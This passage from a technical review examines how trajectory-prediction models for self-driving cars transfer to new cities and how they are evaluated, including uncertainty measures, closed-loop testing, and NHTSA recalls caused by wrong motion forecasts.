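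Some of that correlation probably has little to do with transfer. The errors are in metres, so they are larger on motorways than among pedestrians whichever model makes the forecast. Differences in average speed alone gave a correlation of 0.62. Dividing each error by that of a model trained on the test dataset would correct for this. Still, the method did well when Westny and colleagues left WOMD and two other datasets out of the network's training. It placed WOMD close to Argoverse, and the other two close to similar German recordings.

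*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) makes the claim in its title about world models, which are networks that learn to predict how a scene will develop. It uses about 63,000 nuPlan scenarios from four cities and 200,000 from Argoverse 2, and tests on Argoverse 2. The result agrees with UniTraj's equal-size experiment. However, the paper scores models by surprise, meaning how unexpected the new scenes are under each model, and a low surprise score doesn't guarantee accurate position forecasts.

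Simulated data has been less useful so far. Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 30,000 computer-generated scenes, and its brier-minFDE on nuScenes was 14.35, compared with 3.55 after training on nuScenes. Training on the generated scenes first and then on nuScenes gave 3.56, so the generated scenes did not improve the result.

Recent work on using large pretrained models in new cities mostly concerns planning. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) cites work by the company Wayve as evidence that large models can drive in a new city without retraining if the city is similar enough to those in their training data. Cities with clearly different traffic still required recordings of local driving. The paper's method, NOMAD, aims to adapt a driving policy without such recordings. If prediction follows the same pattern, larger models will transfer to more cities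 but still need testing in each new one.

### The Shifts dataset and retention curves

A predictor that does badly in a new city is less dangerous if it also outputs high uncertainty there. The Shifts dataset, which Malinin, Band and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests for this and is the basis of the Yandex challenge described earlier. All the dataset's driving scenes come from one organisation, so city and weather vary while the recording method stays largely the same.

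According to De Vita and colleagues, the dataset has about 388,000 training sequences and 37,000 test sequences from six places, including Moscow, Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. Each sequence has 5 seconds of history and 5 seconds of future. They list Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv as the cities missing from the training data, but in the challenge the missing cities were Innopolis and Ann Arbor. Rain, sleet and snow also appear only in the test data.

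Models in Shifts output forecasts and an uncertainty score for each scene. A retention curve shows whether that score is useful. The evaluator keeps the forecasts the model is most certain about and replaces the rest with the ground truth. The curve plots the average error over all scenes against the share of forecasts kept.

Suppose a model has errors of 1, 1, 2 and 8 m in four scenes, and its uncertainty rises in the same order. The evaluator keeps the most certain forecasts first and counts each dropped forecast as zero error. The average error over all four scenes is 0 with no forecasts kept, and 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3 m with one, two, three and four kept. The area under the curve of average error against the fraction of forecasts kept is 0.81 m. If the uncertainty order were reversed, the averages would be 2, 2.5, 2.75 and 3 m, and the area would be 2.19 m. Random uncertainty scores would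 give an area of about 1.5 m.

A smaller area is better, but it can result from either small errors or informative uncertainty scores. A second model with errors half as large and random uncertainty scores would have an area of about 0.75, which is smaller than the first model's. Dividing the area by the average error removes the effect of overall error size, giving 0.27 for the first model and 0.5 for the second.

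### Detecting an unfamiliar scene

A related task is to recognise scenes that come from a different distribution. De Vita and colleagues do this by adding a small network to an existing predictor. The added network predicts the second half of an agent's observed history from the first half, so its error can be measured without waiting for the future. The method then computes the gradient of this error with respect to the inputs to the network's last layer, and treats a large gradient as a sign of an unfamiliar scene.

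On Shifts, the method had an AUROC of 71.0%, which is the probability that a random shifted scene gets a higher score than a random ordinary one. The best earlier method scored 56.8%, and guessing gives 50%. Using the prediction loss as the score gave 51%. The gradient may work better partly because it gives more weight to confident mistakes. For a bell-shaped forecast with standard deviation $\sigma$, an error of $\epsilon$ produces a gradient of $\epsilon/\sigma^2$. An error of 0.2 m therefore gives a gradient of 20 if $\sigma$ is 0.1 m, while an error of 2 m gives 0.5 if $\sigma$ is 2 m.

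An AUROC of 71% is too low to flag individual shifted scenes reliably. If the scores of ordinary and shifted scenes follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary scenes catches only about 19% of shifted ones. The method looks more promising for checking a whole city, because the average score over 100 independent scenes would separate the two groups almost perfectly.

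The method was less dependable on the original Argoverse dataset, where De Vita and colleagues removed turns or fast trajectories from training. AUROC was 70% to 79%, but unfamiliar scenes often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the reverse of the result on Shifts. They suspect that the unstable training mentioned earlier caused this. Anyone using such a detector would need to know in advance whether a high or a low score indicates an unfamiliar scene, and learning this requires examples of the scenes it is meant to detect.

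A score that detects shift does not necessarily detect errors, since a quiet street in Tel Aviv may be easy to predict and a sudden U-turn in Moscow may be hard. De Vita and colleagues ran a more direct test in a highway simulator, checking whether the score is high one second before a collision. At intersections, its AUROC was 96.1%, compared with 67.9% for the best alternative, and calculating it took 3 to 4 milliseconds. However, the simulated traffic is far simpler than real city traffic, and half of the test episodes ended in a crash. Collisions are much rarer on real roads, so there would be many more false alarms for each one.

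## Whether test results carry over to driving

A large prediction error is harmless if the self-driving car would have driven the same way with a perfect forecast, but a small error can change what the car does. For example, if a cyclist is about to ride half a metre to the right of the car's path, a forecast 0.8 m too far left puts the cyclist in that path, and the car may brake hard unnecessarily.

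Let $\pi(\hat Y)$ be the path the planner chooses when it receives the forecast $\hat Y$, and let $C$ be the cost of driving that path, in risk, delay and discomfort, while the other road users do $Y$. The cost of a prediction error is then

$$C\big(\pi(\hat Y),\,Y\big) - C\big(\pi(Y),\,Y\big).$$

A forecast error does not affect driving if the planner chooses the same path as it would with the correct forecast. The error can even improve driving if the planner is imperfect and the error leads it to choose a more cautious path.

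A recording can't show how a prediction error would affect driving, because other road users respond to what the self-driving car does. Suppose a recorded driver lets the car merge, but the model predicts that the driver won't give way. On the road, the car would slow down, and the driver would probably go first. The prediction would then be correct, even though it counts as an error when scored against the recording.

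Open-loop testing scores forecasts on recordings. In closed-loop testing, a planner uses the forecasts to move a simulated car, and the next forecast starts from the resulting situation.

### Predictors in a reactive simulator

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested eight predictors in SUMMIT, a simulator whose road users react to the self-driving car. The predictors ranged from a constant-velocity rule to the transformer HiVT. They ran each predictor in 50 scenarios and used two planners. RVO chooses a safe velocity for the next moment, while DESPOT plans further ahead and allows for uncertainty. The driving score is the average of safety (how rarely the car came within 1 m of another road user), speed and smoothness.

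They measured each predictor's average error twice, on recordings from the simulator (static error) and while the predictor was driving (dynamic error). A useful error measure should have a correlation near −1 with the driving score. The published differences imply that the correlation for static error was about 0 with RVO and +0.65 with DESPOT, so less accurate predictors seemed to drive better with DESPOT. For dynamic error, the correlation was about −0.77 with RVO and −0.51 with DESPOT.

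Tran and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between static error and driving is 77% explained with RVO, and 70% with DESPOT, by the fact that recorded traffic does not react. These percentages are not shares of a whole, since by the same calculation scoring several modes instead of one explains another 70% with RVO, for a total of 147%. With only eight predictors, a correlation must also exceed about 0.71 in size to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and only the −0.77 does. Dynamic error has another advantage because it comes from the same kind of runs as the driving score, so difficult traffic may raise the error and lower the score even if neither causes the other.

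The time a predictor takes to compute its forecasts also affected driving. When the simulation ran in real time with DESPOT, the constant-velocity rule had a driving score of 0.753 and HiVT 0.616, although HiVT needs only 0.024 seconds per forecast. With 30 times as long to compute, the rule scored 0.761 and HiVT 0.753. Remedies that need more computation, such as smoothing over many noisy copies of the input, could therefore make a car drive worse even if they make its forecasts more robust.

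### The planner's share of the result

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested newer predictors with two other planners. They trained the predictors on nuScenes, Argoverse 2, WOMD and Shifts, then simulated 50 scenes from nuPlan in which the self-driving car and another road user would reach the same point at nearly the same time. One, a simple planner, uses only the most probable mode. The other, a contingency planner, prepares a separate response to each of several modes and delays choosing between them.

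The table gives minFDE in metres, nuPlan's driving score (1 is best) and the number of scenes in which the self-driving car was at fault in a collision. The "Mini" models have 50% to 86% fewer parameters. The oracle outputs the other road users' recorded movements. The kinematic row covers two rules, constant velocity and a version with six modes.

| Predictor | minFDE, training datasets | minFDE, nuPlan | Score, simple planner | Score, contingency planner | Collisions, simple / contingency |
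|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 | 6 / 1 |
| MTR | 1.31 | 1.43 | 0.697 | 0.818 | 6 / 4 |
| MTR-Mini | 1.40 | 1.43 | 0.697 | 0.850 | 8 / 1 |
| Wayformer | 1.07 | 1.23 | 0.654 | 0.837 | 7 / 3 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 1.15 | 1.23 | 0.693 | 0.836 | 5 / 2 |
| AutoBot | 1.27 | 1.46 | 0.585 | 0.790 | 7 / 4 |
| AutoBot-Mini | 3.20 | 2.49 | 0.580 | 0.805 | 7 / 2 |
| Kinematic | 5.37 / 2.60 | 7.85 / 4.32 | 0.697 | 0.748 | 9 / 2 |

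The planner affected driving more than the predictor did. Perfect forecasts with the simple planner scored about the same as kinematic forecasts with the contingency planner. With the contingency planner, driving got noticeably worse only when the average prediction error in simulation exceeded about 1.3 m, which is higher than any learned predictor's average.

AutoBot did particularly badly with the simple planner. Its forecasts changed about twice as much from one moment to the next as those of the larger models, and Bouzidi and colleagues suspect that its most probable mode kept switching. A planner that follows only that mode would then have to keep changing its plan. Standard error measures can't detect this because they score one forecast per scene. Tran and colleagues found only a weak relation between this kind of instability and driving performance, so how much it matters may depend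 on the planner.

Bouzidi and colleagues also stress that MTR-Mini drove better than the full MTR, but the evidence for this is weak. With the contingency planner, the difference arises because MTR had four collisions and MTR-Mini had one, and a scene with such a collision scores zero. In the remaining scenes, MTR averaged about 0.89 and MTR-Mini 0.87. The other road users also replayed their recorded movements, so the experiment does not include the reactions that Tran and colleagues consider most important.

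### Measures designed to match driving

To find a measure that agrees better with driving, Da and colleagues ran MTR, AutoBot and Wayformer with the same planner in 9,059 nuScenes scenes and compared each predictor's error in a scene with the driving score there. Driving scores were higher in scenes with larger errors, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.40. Fast, open traffic probably raises both the error in metres and the efficiency part of the score, which was also higher in those scenes, so the correlations don't mean that errors help. The correlation between error and collisions was close to zero.

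Their alternative, ED-Eva, rewards accuracy in simple scenes and variety among the modes in critical ones:

$$\text{score} = P_c\,D - (1-P_c)\,E .$$

Here $P_c$ is a network's estimate of the probability that the scene is critical, $E$ is the average displacement error and $D$ measures how widely the modes are spread. The score's correlation with driving was 0.22 for MTR, 0.27 for AutoBot and 0.18 for Wayformer. These correlations have the right sign but account for only 3% to 7% of the variation between scenes. The score also doesn't depend on accuracy when $P_c$ is 1, so a predictor can raise it by spreading its modes over places where no car would go.

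ED-Eva is meant to help developers choose between predictors, but these correlations compare scenes for a single predictor. A measure could identify difficult scenes well and still rank predictors wrongly.

Research on planners suggests that open-loop scores predict driving performance better when they measure the consequences of driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight driving systems on two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores planned paths on recordings, and Bench2Drive lets the systems drive in simulation. The overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.90, although some systems ranked differently on the two benchmarks. Bench2Drive's driving score correlated more strongly with NAVSIM's measure of progress along the route (0.83) than with its collision measure (0.45). Some systems avoided collisions by driving so cautiously that they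 lost points for slowness in simulation. These results concern a car's own planned path, so they may not hold for forecasts of other road users.

A single driving score can also hide when a failure begins. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) therefore reports collisions and distance errors separately for every half second up to 6 seconds, which shows when a simulated car starts to drift off course.

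### Robustness scores and driving

These studies relate how well a car drives to its predictor's average error, stability over time, speed of computation or spread of modes. None tests whether driving performance can be predicted from a robustness score, such as the predictor's sensitivity to deleted agents, its certified bounds or its loss of accuracy on withheld scenes.

Bouzidi and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they report errors on nuPlan, which was not used in training. They do not relate these errors to driving, but the table allows a rough check of the relation for the six learned predictors. The next table gives rank correlations, where 1 means predictors with lower values always drove better.

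| Predictors ranked by | Simple planner | Contingency planner |
|---|---|---|
| minFDE on the training datasets | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| minFDE on nuPlan | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Relative rise in minFDE from the first to the second | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Error on nuPlan correlates better with driving performance than ordinary test error does, possibly because the simulated scenes also came from nuPlan. The relative rise in error from the ordinary test to nuPlan is closer to a robustness score, but it has almost no relation to driving performance. AutoBot-Mini did best on this measure, with 22% lower error on nuPlan than on the ordinary test, yet it was among the worst at driving. With six predictors, even a correlation of 0.68 could be due to chance.

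The simulated attacks described earlier, which made a car leave the road or hit others, show that a prediction failure can cause a crash, but not that cars using predictors with better robustness scores crash less often. To test that, researchers could take about 20 predictors with similar ordinary errors but different robustness scores, and run them with the same planner in the same scenes, with and without sensor faults. With 20 predictors, a correlation of about 0.44 would be statistically significant.

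### Two recalls over wrong predictions

Crashes on public roads provide another kind of evidence. In the United States, companies report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Such a report counts as a recall even if the remedy is a software update the company has already installed. In a few of these reports, companies cite a wrong motion prediction.

On March 23, 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out of a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. When the visible rear section slowed down, the software still predicted that it would follow the front section, which it treated as moving forward, so the car braked too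 late.

The fault arrived with a software release in January 2023, so comparing the old and new versions on a slice of articulated vehicles might have exposed it. The recordings would need to label these vehicles specifically, because "vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian" is too coarse, and include enough scenes in which the front section was hidden. Developers could test for the fault more directly with a perturbation, by taking recordings of articulated buses braking and deleting the front section from the input for the last few seconds. The ground truth would still be correct, as with any imitated sensor fault. Withholding articulated vehicles from training would probably have been less useful, because the software already recognised the two sections and linked their movements, and the fault was in how it did this.

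The second recall followed two collisions in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck in the central turn lane was pulling a pickup backwards at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup from behind, the tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. No one was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers 444 vehicles and attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes that error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck.

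Waymo does not describe the path its software predicted. It may have predicted that the pickup would move in the direction it was pointing and so leave the lane. The earlier heading-error experiment tests for a similar weakness, because a model that relies more on heading than on past positions fails in both cases. A closer imitation would rotate the heading at every step of the history, not only the last, and try many angles.

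Developers could also have found the problem by slicing, without labelling towed vehicles. They could calculate the angle between each vehicle's heading and its direction of travel from its observed history, then select every vehicle for which this angle stays large. Most of these would probably be reversing cars, and few might be moving at an angle. Withholding towed vehicles from training would test whether a model can handle an unfamiliar kind of movement, but developers would need to label those vehicles first.

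### Earlier and later cases

In June 2022, a Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic. An approaching car was travelling at about 40 mph in a right-turn lane with a 25 mph limit. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard in the junction. The other car went straight on and hit it.

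The vehicle was in a lane that suggested a turn, but its speed made a turn unlikely. At 40 mph, a turn with a radius of 10 m would require a sideways acceleration of about 32 m/s², several times what tyres can provide, so the driver would have had to slow down a lot first. A slice of vehicles that approach a junction too fast for the manoeuvre their lane requires could expose this weakness, provided the map records which lanes are for turning. Because the slice is defined only by the model's input, the same check would also work as a warning on the road.

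The clearest later case is a collision in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025, between a passenger car and an empty Zoox robotaxi. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a vehicle that creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. The software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would continue into the lane, and plan a path based on that prediction. Zoox found that this happened only above 40 mph.

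Developers could look for this failure in a slice of vehicles emerging from driveways, grouped by the robotaxi's speed. But minFDE might still miss it, because a single improbable mode in which the vehicle stops in the right place would bring minFDE close to zero, and brier-minFDE would add only a small penalty. The test would need to score the probabilities more strictly, or run the forecasts through a planner. The error also matters less at lower speeds, because a slower car has more time to recover from a wrong forecast. At a braking rate of 4 m/s², a car needs about 40 m to stop from 40 mph and 16 m from 25 mph.

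A forecast can also create danger by making the car too cautious. Zoox (2025) reported two incidents from April 2024 in which its test vehicles braked unnecessarily hard and motorcycles hit them from behind. In one, the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision". That suggests a wrong forecast, but Zoox does not say which part of the software was responsible.

The cause is also unclear in a recall from 2026. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records an investigation of Avride, opened in May, over cars that changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to avoid obstacles. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) refers to inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence", which could result from a fault in planning, prediction or both.

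Two other recent recalls concern failures that a robust predictor would not have prevented. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) covers vehicles that might not detect people lying next to them, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers heavy smoke.

### Limits of the recall evidence

These filings are too few to show which prediction failures are most common, and they rarely include prediction errors that did not lead to a crash. Whether a case becomes public can also depend on negotiations between a company and the regulator. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) explains that NHTSA suggested filing a recall as the way to inform the public about the left-turn crash. Zoox told NHTSA that its braking incidents were not defects, but later filed a recall in light of the agency's position.

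Each crash also had several causes. The oncoming driver in 2022 was speeding in the wrong lane, and the tow truck in Phoenix was towing improperly. In the bus crash, a planner that kept a longer distance might have stopped in time despite the wrong forecast. The two Phoenix collisions are effectively one case, because both involved the same software and the same pickup.

Estimating a failure rate requires a count of the times nothing went wrong, and only one of these filings includes that count. Cruise reported one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. With only one event, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 5 million. Even this range may be misleading, because Cruise published the count only after the crash. The rate also leaves out wrong forecasts that the planner or another driver compensated for in time.

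A suitable test is easier to identify after a crash than before it. Before December 2023, a vehicle towed backwards at an angle was one of a great many unusual scenes a developer could have tested.
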